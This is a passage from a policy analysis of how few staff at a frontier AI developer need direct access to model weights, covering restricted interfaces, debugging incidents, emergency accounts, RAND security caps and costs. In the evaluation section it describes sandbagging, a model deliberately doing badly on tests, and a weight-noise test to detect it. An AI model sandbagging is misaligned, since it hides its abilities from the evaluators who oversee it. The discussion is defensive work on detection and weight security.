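Miller and colleagues appear to support that view. They identified 258 uses of open models in research papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to weights, and 27% of these involved examining a model's internals. They conclude that such work "predominantly" requires weights. However, they compared open models with the services that companies sell to the public, which reveal almost nothing about a model's internals. They acknowledge that a developer could in theory give researchers far more access through an interface, and say that companies hold back partly to protect their intellectual property. Their figure therefore reflects how little outsiders can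 do with today's commercial services, and a developer can't use it to estimate how many of its own researchers would still need the weights if they had a good internal tool.

Some interpretability researchers believe that a large majority of interpretability work on frontier models would be possible with two operations, recording the residual stream and adding to it, perhaps at a single layer. They say the field has largely moved on from intricate patching of individual attention patterns. Others expect that a tool limited to these operations would be complicated to build and would cover only a small subset of the research. Both opinions are informal, and neither group has counted how many of a developer's actual projects such a tool would support.

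The first group has the better case when it comes to established methods. Probes, steering and autoencoders need only activations, and restricting researchers to the residual stream also blocks the easiest way to recover weights from activations. Attribution and circuit tracing need more functions, but the server can calculate the gradients and matrix products and return the scores. The second group has a point about new methods, because a researcher who is inventing one doesn't yet know which numbers will be useful, and each request for another function means another review.

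Many projects don't need a frontier model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Academic researchers may have had little choice, because large models are expensive and difficult to run. Staff at a frontier developer have the hardware and probably study large models more often. But they can still develop a method on a small model, with full access to its weights, and then apply it to a frontier model through the restricted interface.

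The balance could change if weight decomposition becomes a standard tool, because more projects would then have to process all the weights. A mature version of the method could still run as reviewed code, however. Researchers need unrestricted access most while they are still developing the method.

### What is left for the isolated network

That leaves a fairly short list of work for the isolated network:

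- developing weight decomposition on a full-size model;
- reading individual matrices closely to work out what calculation they perform;
- exploring the differences between two checkpoints without knowing in advance what to look for;
- finding out why the restricted interface and the real model give different results.

Parts of this could also run on a server with an output limit. A researcher who wants the largest 100 changes in each matrix can submit a program and get a short list back. The isolated network is better when each look at the data raises a new question, because the researcher would otherwise have to write a new program to fetch each small table.

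Comparing checkpoints is cheap because a program can load one matrix from each checkpoint at a time, so it needs only a disk that holds both files and perhaps a single GPU. Running the model costs much more. A 1 TB model needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its weights. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the price implied by figures from Solaiman and colleagues, those chips cost about $325,000, not including servers.

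Weight decomposition is the most expensive method. In the version by Braun and colleagues, every part is as large as the whole model, so splitting a 1 TB model into only 20 parts would produce 20 TB of weights. Holding them in memory would take 250 chips, which would cost over $6 million, and training would take more. Later versions use smaller parts, but a developer would still want to be sure the method works on small models before buying the chips to run it on a large one.

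A frontier developer can afford any of these sums. It will probably find it harder to accept that the chips sit idle whenever nobody is in the room, because the rest of the company can't run jobs on them. Researchers also lose time to travel and approvals. If they discover a mistake in the code only once they are inside, they may have to fix it without the colleague who wrote it.

AI assistants that run outside the room can't help them, but the company could run a second copy of the frontier model already in the room as an assistant. That would take at least 13 more chips, and the assistant's work would have to stay inside until someone approved its release.

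## Evaluation, debugging and running the systems

Interpretability researchers have the strongest case for reading a model's weights. Evaluation staff have a much weaker one, because they mostly study a model's behavior. Engineers who train and serve models rarely need to know the value of any weight, but many can read the weights anyway because they control the machines.

### Tests that need only text

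In a typical evaluation, a program sends the model a set of tasks, collects the replies and scores them. In longer tests, the model works for hours with tools, for example writing code and running it on a test machine, but only text passes between the model and that machine. The evaluator must be able to send many requests automatically and know exactly which version of the model answered.

Evaluators often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Suppose a developer puts 500 difficult biology questions to a model, which refuses 200 and answers 240 of the other 300 correctly. It scores 48% overall and 80% on the questions it attempted, but nobody knows how it would have done on the 200 it refused. A criminal who stole the model could remove the refusals, so the developer needs to know how it scores without them.

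The evaluator can use such a version through the same kind of interface as any other, but the version needs its own access list because anyone on that list can get dangerous help from it. RAND's advice against interfaces that bypass the usual limits and monitoring, mentioned earlier, suggests logging every request and closing the interface when the tests end. The stored copy needs at least as much protection as the main model, since a thief could use it without any further training.

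Some tests need only text that the public doesn't see, even though they seem to require a look inside the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. An evaluator can learn a lot from the full reasoning about whether a model planned to deceive someone.

Developers also test checkpoints during training. An automated job can load each new checkpoint, run the tests and post the scores, so the evaluation team never has to open the file.

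### Bucknall and Trager's study of access needs

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what access different kinds of safety research require. They sorted access into five categories: sampling text from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as the training data or smaller versions of the same model. They recorded which kinds of access 66 safety papers used and interviewed 12 researchers. Each paper either came from one of five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or cited their work.

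Fifteen of the papers were about evaluation. Five of these used only a model behind a commercial interface, five used only a model the researchers' own organisation had built, two used open models, and three used a mixture. Only one of the other 51 papers relied on a commercial interface alone. In interviews, researchers also said that they could still do plenty of useful evaluation with only text input and output, though preferably with fine-tuning as well.

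The study probably overstates how much access evaluation needs, because it recorded the access researchers used rather than the access they needed. An employee of a model's developer may load the weights out of habit and then only prompt the model. But the interviewees expected behavioural tests to become less adequate as models grew more capable. They hoped that interpretability would eventually help with evaluation, but disagreed about how realistic this was.

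Bucknall and Trager were interested in researchers outside the companies, and the papers date from before April 2023. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that research on access has concentrated on the public and neglected groups such as companies' own employees. They also found very little data on the benefits and risks of each kind of access. The 2023 study is therefore useful for its list of what researchers do with models, but a developer can't use it to work out how many of its evaluators need more than text.

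### The RUSI report on outside evaluators

The most detailed recent work, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), is also about outsiders. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

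Evaluators' access can be divided into three levels. At the lowest level, they send prompts and see the output. At the middle level, they may also be able to fine-tune the model and see the probabilities of output tokens, the model's full written reasoning and selected activations. At the highest level, they have access to everything, including the weights, all activations and the training data.

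Hurel and colleagues then give what they describe as indicative ratings of how much each type of access contributes to several risks. For model theft, they rate reading a model's internals "high" and sending it queries "medium", the latter because someone can train an imitation on the answers. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access overall, since an attacker could plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user.

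The top level is too broad for a developer that wants a short access list. It groups people who record every activation with people who can download the model, although a well-designed interface can allow recording and prevent downloading. The recommended precautions are more helpful: protected hardware for work with weights, environments that data can't leave, logs of each session, and permissions that expire automatically. These would all work for employees too.

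The report also describes how deeper access is becoming an official demand. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code doesn't define "sufficient". A developer that builds restricted interfaces for its staff could offer some of them to outside evaluators, which would spread the cost.

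### Tests that need more than text

A model may have an ability that it doesn't show when asked, so an evaluator can fine-tune it on examples of the task and test it again. As Bucknall and Trager explain, this makes sense if fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. The evaluator can use a fine-tuning service without direct access to the weights, but the service should be able to change all of them. LoRA did far worse than full fine-tuning on some tasks with many steps, so a test that relied on it could miss a dangerous ability.

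An evaluator may also want to run a probe during a test, for example to check whether the model's activations suggest that it represents an answer as false. The server can apply the probe and send back one score per reply. Bucknall and Trager point out that even someone training a new probe may not need to see the activations used as training data.

The most unusual test looks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The evaluator adds random noise to the weights:

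*W*′ = *W* + *σE*

Here *W* is one of the model's matrices, *E* is a matrix of random numbers of the same size, and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. Noise normally lowers a model's score. But if the model is holding back, a little noise may disrupt that behaviour before it damages the underlying ability, and the score goes up. A rise is a reason to investigate further, but a model may still be holding back even if its score doesn't rise.

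Although this test changes every weight, the evaluator doesn't have to see any of them. With five noise levels, ten random draws at each level and 500 questions, the model gives 25,000 answers, but the result is only 50 scores, or 200 bytes. A reviewed function could run the test. It should generate the noise itself and cap *σ*, because a user who could mask a matrix with chosen numbers could more easily work out the matrices next to it. The noisy model also has to stay on the guarded server, since a copy with slight noise is almost as valuable to a thief as the original.

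A restricted interface could therefore run all three tests. Inventing a new test of this kind is harder, but the evaluator can usually start on an open model.

### Faults that leave the weights alone

When a model's answers get worse, the weights are rarely the cause. The software around the model may have sent the request to the wrong server, changed the prompt or mishandled the reply.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such faults from March and April 2026 in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from conversations, and a new instruction to keep replies short made the model's code worse. Engineers found the causes with user reports, code review and repeated tests in which they removed one line of the instructions at a time, none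 of which requires access to the weights.

These faults were still hard to find. The deletion bug got past human and automated reviews, and confirming its cause took more than a week. Anthropic's pre-release evaluations showed no problem with the short-reply instruction, but a broader set later found a 3% drop on one test. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model gets about 80% of 500 questions right, chance alone typically moves the difference between two independent runs by about 2.5 percentage points. With 5,000 questions, this falls to 0.8 points. The engineers needed more and better tests, which can be run by sending the model text and reading its replies.

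Other faults are in the code that runs the model. In February 2024, ChatGPT began producing nonsense. OpenAI (2024) traced this to kernels (small programs that each do one calculation on a chip) that gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations. An engineer can test a kernel by feeding it random numbers and comparing the results with those of a slower program known to be correct.

*Ekka* (2026), from the University of Washington, gives a rough idea of how common each cause is. It covers silent errors (wrong output without a crash) in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models. About 31% of these errors came from the serving framework, 26% from the code for a particular model, 25% from kernels and similar components, and 19% from numerical precision alone.

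Engineers can reproduce many errors in the first three groups with a small model or made-up numbers. Precision errors more often depend on the real weights. For example, one common 16-bit format can't store a number above 65,504. The real model might exceed that limit on one prompt in a thousand, even if a model with random weights never does. An engineer would have to run the real model to locate the problem, but would only need to see the largest activation in each layer. If precision errors are as common at frontier developers, perhaps a fifth of silent errors call for this kind of access, though developers' own software may well fail in different ways.

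### How Anthropic traced a numerical error

The best-documented numerical case comes from August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first bug to August 5 and links to a technical postmortem. InfoQ's summary, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), describes three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted output on Google's TPU chips. The third was a fault in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for those chips.

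The compiler fault affected how Claude picked its next token. A model calculates a probability for every possible token, discards the unlikely ones and draws one of the rest at random. Claude is spread across many chips, which must all identify the same tokens as the most likely.

According to the postmortem, the model calculated these probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler switched some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.7. The 16-bit format can't represent 0.7 exactly, so it stores about 0.6992. If one step records the highest probability as 0.7000 and a second step keeps only tokens whose stored probability reaches that value, the second step drops the most likely token.

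In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the August change and replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

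The postmortem describes user reports, a history of recent changes, the code that picks tokens, and tests on the affected chips, but it doesn't say who had access to the weights during the search. The engineers eventually reduced the fault to a short program, which they sent to the compiler's developers. Anthropic is very unlikely to have sent Claude's weights with it, so the program must have reproduced the fault without them.

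Before that, somebody probably had to run the real model on the real hardware, because the bug appeared and disappeared with small changes in the surrounding conditions. A server with an output limit would have been enough, since the engineer could have run the shortcut and the exact method on the same probabilities and taken out only a count of how often they disagreed. Anthropic says its privacy rules slowed its engineers down by limiting their access to users' conversations.

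AI agents now do some of this debugging. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when users complained about OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2025, the team found a mixture of smaller causes rather than one large one, and that Codex helped run tests and examine obscure parts of the software. An agent doing this work should get the same restricted access as the engineer it works for.

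### When a training run fails

Debugging a failed training run is the strongest case for access to the real model. Suppose the loss, which should fall slowly, triples at step 41,000. The cause might be a bad batch of data, too high a learning rate, a faulty chip or a number too large for its format. Some of these faults appear only with the exact weights the model had at that step.

To repeat the failure, the engineer needs the weights and the rest of the training state, including the optimiser's running averages, the random seeds and the position in the data. In a common setup, a checkpoint holds a precise copy of each weight and its two running averages, at four bytes each. A model with 500 billion weights takes up 1 TB at two bytes per weight, but its checkpoint takes up 6 TB.

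Nobody has to download those 6 TB, because a replay service could load the last good checkpoint, repeat 200 steps and record the size of each matrix's gradient at each step. With 700 matrices, that is 140,000 numbers, or 560 KB. Sending them would take almost an hour and a half under RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour for the whole server. The service should first send the numbers for the ten matrices with the largest jumps, which take up only 8 KB and may show where the problem began.

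The service can check for a faulty chip by repeating one step on another machine and comparing the results. The engineer only needs to know whether they match.

Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure may require code that nobody has written or reviewed yet. If a run uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, every idle hour costs $40,000, and the 24-hour delay that RAND recommends at SL4 for changes to sensitive code would cost $960,000. A few training engineers therefore need permission to run their own diagnostic code at short notice, under an output limit. If that fails, they might need the isolated network. Moving a large run there is impractical, so they could take only a checkpoint and study it on fewer chips.

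### Pretraining and placeholder weights

A pretraining run starts from random weights, so on the first day only the design and the code are worth stealing. Staff can easily prepare a run without access to valuable weights by testing the software on random weights and using small models to choose the data and settings. Once the run has started, they mostly watch graphs of loss, speed and hardware errors.

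The people who start, stop and adjust a training run have to control the training program, which can give them direct access to the weights, just as a fine-tuning script can. They should be able to choose from a set of approved commands, such as lowering the learning rate or skipping a batch, and a second person should review any other change.

Random weights are just as useful for performance engineers, who try to make models faster and cheaper to run. Multiplying a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix by a list of 10,000 numbers takes 100 million multiplications whatever the numbers are. An engineer can therefore fill a model of the right shape with random weights and measure its speed, memory use and traffic between chips. vLLM already has a setting for this. Nobody has to store or move the random weights, because each machine can generate them from a short seed.

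The results can mislead in a few cases:

- **Models made of experts:** The real model may send many more tokens to some experts than to others, which creates bottlenecks that random weights don't reproduce.
- **Drafting with a small model:** Some systems let a small model guess several tokens and use the large one to check them. The time saved depends on how often the guesses are right, and with random weights they almost never are.
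- **Length of replies:** A random model produces gibberish and doesn't know when to stop, so the engineer has to set realistic lengths by hand.
- **Power:** Chips use less power on very regular numbers and may run faster as a result, so filling the model with zeros would make it look too fast.

An automated job can settle these points by timing the finished code on the real model and returning the measurements. The engineer does most of the work before that, while still trying things out.

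Placeholder weights still reveal the model's architecture. RAND notes that many more people, including engineers who work on efficiency, need details of the architecture than need the weights. A developer can deny these engineers access to the weights, but it can't keep the architecture secret from them.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits so that a model takes up less memory and usually runs faster. In a simple version, the software divides each weight *w* by a scale *s*, rounds the result to a whole number *q*, and stores *q*:

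*q* = round(*w* / *s*)

When the model runs, it uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. With four bits, *q* might range from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, *s* is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. But if the group contains one weight of 7.0, *s* has to be 1.0, and 0.34 becomes 0. A few unusually large weights can therefore make the other weights in their group much less accurate.

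Engineers can use placeholder weights to measure how fast a quantized model runs, but not how good its answers are. Quantization also has to read every real weight. An automated job can do this, keep the quantized model on the guarded server, and return test scores and the rounding error for each matrix. It can also return histograms showing how the weights are distributed, which take 280 KB in total for 700 matrices with 100 bars each. Engineers can develop new quantization methods on open models, but each method needs a final test on the real model because the largest models may have outliers that small ones lack.

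A quantised model is a new full copy of the weights, so the developer should guard it like the original and delete failed versions.

### Checkpoints and deployment

Training software has to save checkpoints automatically. A run that saves one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 checkpoints, and at 6 TB each they would fill about 13,000 TB. If RAND's rule for SL3 covers checkpoints, it seems to require a group of senior staff to approve each copy by hand, which no group could do. A workable alternative is for them to approve the program and the storage location in advance, so that the program can save and delete checkpoints only there.

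Restoring a checkpoint can work the same way. An engineer asks the service to load a checkpoint onto a particular cluster, and the service checks that the cluster is approved. The service also compares checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to confirm that the file arrived undamaged. The engineer sees the result of the comparison without opening the file.

Deployment is even more repetitive, because software has to load the weights onto servers throughout the day as machines fail, demand rises and new versions replace old ones. The software's account needs to read the weights, while the serving engineers need to see error rates and response times and be able to order a restart or a return to an earlier version. A person has to decide about copying the weights only when deployment moves to a new site.

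These services reduce the number of people with access, but each service account becomes a valuable target. The developer therefore has to restrict who can log in as the service, change its code or edit its list of approved locations, and should count those people as technically able to access the weights.

### Administrators who could read the weights

Many administrators could read the weights without ever needing to:

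- Someone with full control of a server can usually read its memory and disks.
- Someone who manages the cluster can start a job under a researcher's account.
- Someone who manages accounts can join the group that may open checkpoints.
- Someone who runs backups handles complete copies of disks.
- Someone who maintains the system that builds software can alter a program after the review.

These people may not appear on any list of approved readers, and some may not know that they can read the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate access to computing infrastructure "high" for both stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended, and call it the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

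A developer can remove much of administrators' ability to read the weights without disrupting their work. If a separate team controls the encryption keys, storage and backup administrators see only encrypted files. Confidential computing hardware similarly encrypts a server's memory. Account managers can still change permissions, but the system can require a second person to approve any change to the groups with access to the weights, and alert the security team. Administrators who could previously read the weights alone would then need a colleague's help.

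Until these controls are in place, the developer has to count the administrators, however good their record.

### Emergency access

Automated services sometimes break, and the people who repair them may need more access than usual. Companies often prepare emergency accounts for this, known as break-glass accounts. An on-call engineer can use one to get direct access without waiting for the normal approval. The system alerts the security team, records what the engineer does and withdraws the access after a few hours.

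Emergency access is better than giving the same engineer permanent access, but it can make the list of people who can get direct access to the weights much longer. A report on permanent access would not count people who have only emergency access. Suppose six systems can reach the weights and each has eight engineers who take turns being on call. If all of them can use the emergency account for their system, 48 people can get direct access, even if there are only three emergencies a year. If a quarter of them change jobs during the year and are replaced, 60 people have had that ability within twelve months.

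Allowing only the engineer on call to use the account reduces the number of people with access at any moment to six, but all 48 still have access at some point. The company can reduce that total by training one team of ten to handle emergency access for all six systems. When something breaks, the specialist explains what to do and a member of this team does it. Repairs may take longer because the team member knows the system less well.

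Requiring two people to open an emergency account protects against a single insider, although it means having two people on call at night. An attacker might also cause a failure on purpose and wait for someone to open the account, so it should give access only to the broken system and, where possible, let the engineer repair the service without reading the weights. Most serving failures need a restart or an older version of the software, and neither requires reading the weights.

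Each use of the account should lead to a review of why the normal tools weren't enough. If engineers open it every week to restart the same service, the company should add a restart command to the normal tools.

### The least access for each task

The table assumes that the developer has built the services described above. Where it hasn't, people will need more access until it does.

| Task | Least access that suffices |
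|---|---|
| Testing abilities and behaviour | Text in and out, often from a version without refusals |
| Testing for hidden abilities | A fine-tuning service that can change all the weights |
| Using a probe during a test | A function that reads activations and returns scores |
| Testing for sandbagging with noise | A reviewed function that adds the noise and returns scores |
| Scoring each new checkpoint | None for staff; an automated job loads the weights |
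| Finding faults in prompts, routing or products | Logs, code, and text in and out |
| Finding faults in kernels or serving code | Placeholder weights or a small model |
| Finding numerical errors that depend on the real weights | Own code under an output limit |
| Diagnosing a failed training run | A replay service; for unfamiliar failures, own code under an output limit |
| Preparing and steering a pretraining run | Placeholder weights and small models, then approved commands |
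| Improving speed and memory use | Placeholder weights, with an automated final test on the real model |
| Quantising a model | None for staff; an automated job reads and converts the weights |
| Saving and restoring checkpoints | None for staff; a service does it within approved locations |
| Moving a model to a new site | Copy permission, without the ability to read |
| Deploying and restarting a model | None for staff; a service loads the weights |
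| Administering servers, storage and accounts | None |
| Repairing a service when the normal tools fail | Temporary access to the broken system, opened by two people |

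## Working out a number for one developer

A developer first has to decide what to count before it can turn a list of tasks into a number of people. The method below counts people with direct access to the developer's most capable models, released or not. People with permission to copy weights need a separate count, and so do people with access to older models that could still do serious harm.

1. List every task that touched the weights in the last three months, using system logs as well as what the teams report. Job titles are a poor guide, since two research engineers may do completely different work.
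2. Give each task the least access that suffices, and note whether the interface for it exists yet.
3. Count the people who do the tasks that no existing interface covers. Someone who does three of these tasks counts once.
4. Add anyone who can read the weights without needing to, such as an administrator, until the company removes that ability.
5. Add enough people to cover absences and emergencies.
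6. Make access temporary, and take people off the list if they haven't used it for three months.

The logs only help if they cover every copy of the weights. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The company should search for such copies before counting, because anyone who can unlock such a laptop may have direct access.

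### Cover for absences and emergencies

If people are away on 20% of working days and only one person can do a task, nobody is available on 50 of the year's 250 working days. A second person cuts this to about ten days, and a third cuts it to two, as long as they don't all take their holidays together.

Splitting the work among small teams therefore makes the access list longer. If five tasks each need one person a day and each has its own team of three, the company needs 15 people. A combined team whose members can all do any of the five tasks needs only ten people to be about as reliable. The company has to train them, but that may be cheaper than building another interface.

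Staff also need to be on call for emergencies at night. If opening an emergency account takes two people and nobody should be on call more than one week in five, the rota needs ten people.

### An invented developer with 2,000 technical staff

The developer in this table is invented, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Group | Staff | Direct access without restricted interfaces | Direct access with them |
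|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Evaluation | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Pretraining and infrastructure | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| Serving | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Others | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,060 | 110 |

Without restricted interfaces, 90% of fine-tuning staff have direct access, in line with Shlegeris's guess. Half the evaluators load the model themselves, and the other half only send it text. Everyone in interpretability, pretraining, infrastructure and serving has direct access, either through their usual tools or because they control the machines. In total, 53% of technical staff have direct access. That is probably too high for a developer that has already cut standing access, as Anthropic reports doing, but it is a plausible starting point for one that hasn't.

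Even with the interfaces, 40 fine-tuning researchers need direct access to test new optimisers and adjust very large runs. Twenty interpretability researchers need it to develop new methods, and 30 training engineers need it to diagnose unfamiliar failures. Ten serving engineers need it to trace numerical errors, and the emergency team adds another ten people. These figures include cover for absences. The total is 110 people, or 5.5% of technical staff.

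### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes one assumption about the developer with restricted interfaces and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | New total |
|---|---|
| A quarter of fine-tuning staff keep direct access, not a tenth | 170 |
| A quarter of pretraining and infrastructure staff keep it, not a tenth | 155 |
| 5% of the "others" are administrators who can grant it to themselves | 150 |
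| Half the interpretability researchers keep it, not a fifth | 140 |
| A fifth of serving engineers keep it, not a tenth | 130 |
| 5% of evaluators keep it, not none | 120 |
| All of these at once | 315 |

The fine-tuning assumption matters most because that group is large. If the fine-tuning interface failed completely and 360 people kept direct access, the total would be 430. Interpretability is the most disputed case, but even if all 100 interpretability researchers kept direct access, the total would be only 190. A developer that wants a reliable count should therefore start by checking which of its fine-tuning jobs an interface could handle.

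Administrators are easy to overlook, and leaving them out matters more when the total is small. Forty of them would add about 4% to the total of 1,060, but more than a third to the total of 110.

Even with every pessimistic assumption in the table, the total is less than a third of 1,060. The developer can be fairly confident that good interfaces would remove most direct access, but not that the right number is 110.

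### What rotas and isolated rooms can remove

Temporary access reduces how many people can read the weights at once. If each of the 110 people needs access on two of the 21 working days in a month, and permissions expire every evening, about ten people have access on an average day (110 × 2/21). This helps against an attacker who takes over an account, because about nine in ten accounts can't open the weights on a given day. The attacker could still request access or wait, so someone should check each request. Temporary access does less to stop an employee who plans a theft and can wait for a day when they have access.

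All 110 people on the list still have access at some point. To shorten the list, the company has to give the work to fewer people. If 30 training engineers each take one week in five, six are on duty at a time. The company could instead have 12 of them cover every shift for six months, which would take the other 18 off the list. But the 12 would be on duty every other week, and fewer people would stay in practice at diagnosing failed runs.

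Most of the 110 could give up unrestricted access. The 20 interpretability researchers could work in an isolated room. If each needs it one day a week, an average of four would use it each day, so six seats would probably be enough. The 40 fine-tuning researchers, the 30 training engineers and the ten serving engineers who trace numerical errors could run their code on a server with an output limit.

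That would leave only the emergency team of ten with unrestricted access, with two of them on call at a time. SL3 forbids unrestricted reading even for them, so their accounts would also have to go through the output-limited server. The server would then have 90 users and the isolated room 20, within RAND's caps of 100 and 50.

The pessimistic total of 315 would exceed SL3's limits. The 50 interpretability researchers would fill the isolated room's quota, and the other 265 people would far exceed the server's cap. The company would have to improve its interfaces, remove the administrators' ability to read the weights, or accept that it doesn't meet SL3.

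### Whether a cap should grow with the company

In late 2023, a few months before RAND published its caps, Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, according to VentureBeat. A cap of 100 people would have covered about a third of them. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives the same figure for Anthropic and 770 for OpenAI. Both companies now employ thousands of people, so the same cap covers a far smaller share of their staff.

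The table applies RAND's SL3 benchmarks to companies of different sizes. The figures of 2,000 and 5,000 are only examples.

| Employees | Cap of 100 (code under an output limit) | Cap of 50 (isolated network) | Cap of 20 (copying) | Minimum security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (Anthropic, late 2023) | 33% | 17% | 7% | 24 |
| 770 (OpenAI, late 2023) | 13% | 6% | 3% | 39 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 100 |
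| 5,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.4% | 250 |

RAND scales the security team with the company, at 5% of staff once 5% exceeds two dozen people, but keeps the access caps fixed. It doesn't explain the difference, but there is a good reason for it. A larger company needs more security staff because it has more laptops, offices and accounts to protect, but the chance that someone leaks the weights depends on how many people can read them, not on the size of the company.

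A cap set as a share of staff can rise quickly. According to Pasricha, Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees. If it had allowed a third of its staff to have access, the limit would have risen from 28 people to 100 within a year, even though nothing had made each person less likely to leak. A fixed cap can be too high to restrict access at a small company. A cap of 100 would have excluded nobody at Anthropic in early 2023, so a small developer has to rely on its list of tasks to limit access.

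There are better arguments for a higher cap at a large company. It may train several models at once on different clusters, and each may need its own specialists. It can also afford better vetting and monitoring, which reduce the risk per person. If the cap is too tight, people may share accounts or use emergency access for routine work, making the official access list inaccurate.

RAND doesn't say whether its caps apply to each model or to the whole company. Under a per-model cap, a developer with three frontier models could give each a separate group of 100 people. Each model would be as safe from insiders as if it were the company's only one, but the chance of losing at least one model would be up to three times as high. Each model gets that protection only if the groups don't overlap and nobody can move freely between the clusters.

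A fixed cap is the better default for direct access, while the number of people who use restricted interfaces can grow with the company. Hiring 1,000 salespeople, for example, doesn't justify raising the cap. A developer that wants to raise it should show that the extra people have tasks no interface covers, and that it has reduced the risk per person. When risks are small, doubling the list from 50 to 100 people keeps the total risk about the same only if each person becomes half as likely to leak the weights.

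### What the restrictions cost

At the invented developer, 950 people lose direct access. If working through interfaces takes up 2% of each person's time, or about five working days a year, the company loses 19 person-years of work annually. The loss would be about 5 person-years at 0.5% and 95 at 10%.

The company also has to build the interfaces. If that takes 30 engineers one year, and 10 then maintain the interfaces and review new functions, the total is 49 person-years in the first year and 29 in each later year. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, 29 person-years cost $14.5 million, not including extra hardware.

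Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how much the restrictions reduce the risk of theft. Nevo considers the weights worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. If a theft would cost the company $300 million, the restrictions have to reduce the yearly chance of a theft by about 5 percentage points to pay for themselves. Taking direct access away from 950 people achieves that reduction if each would otherwise have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year.

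That is a low threshold, but the calculation leaves out a lot. The 950 people can still misuse an interface, so the risk they pose doesn't fall to zero. The company keeps its own copy after a theft and might lose much less than $300 million. The public might lose much more if the thief used the model for an attack, and a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft.

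The average of 2% may also obscure the most harmful delays. Five lost days a year are a nuisance if spread evenly, but a five-day delay in fixing the main training run leaves thousands of chips idle. The company should therefore give the fastest reviews and the best tools to the teams that can hold up everyone else.

### The evidence on lost productivity

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over details at SL3, where some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. The most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that the experts expected to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Their estimates of this harm varied widely and were opinions rather than measurements.

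The timings for nnsight and Tinker each cover one tool, and Anthropic's October 2026 update gave no figure for the productivity lost in its secure prototypes. None of these sources gives a developer a percentage for its whole staff.

A developer could run its own trial by giving one group of researchers the interface, letting another group keep direct access, and comparing how long similar tasks take. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks needed in each group is:

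16 × (*s* / *d*)²

Here *s* is how much task lengths typically vary, as a share of the average, and *d* is the slowdown the company wants to detect. If task lengths typically vary by half the average, detecting a 10% slowdown takes about 400 tasks per group. Forty people in each group could complete those tasks in ten weeks at one task a week. Detecting a 2% slowdown takes about 10,000 tasks per group, which would take all 400 of the invented developer's fine-tuning staff most of a year.

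A trial can therefore show whether an interface seriously slows people down, but it will rarely be precise enough to detect a 2% difference. Researchers are slower with any new tool at first, so the company should exclude the first few weeks of data. It should also record which tasks people gave up on, since an interface may barely reduce average speed while making some experiments impossible.

### The case that speed comes first

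Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He added that moving fast matters more to these leaders than being secure, even against the United States' greatest adversaries. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) quotes the post. DePue describes what leaders want but doesn't estimate how much time they would lose to security.

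Their financial plans help explain this attitude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If better AI speeds up AI development, a small delay now could become a larger one later. A company that thinks it is in such a race will be reluctant to slow down hundreds of researchers to prevent a theft that may never happen.

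The likely delay is small, however. If access restrictions slowed all work by 2%, a model that would have taken six months to develop would be finished less than four days late. The delay should be even shorter at the invented developer, where only about half the technical staff lose access. A measure that slowed work by 20% would add more than five weeks, so the argument for speed would be much stronger against it.

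A theft can also destroy the lead that the company is trying to protect. A company worried mainly about competition therefore has a reason to accept some delay, especially if the rival has the computing power to use what it steals.

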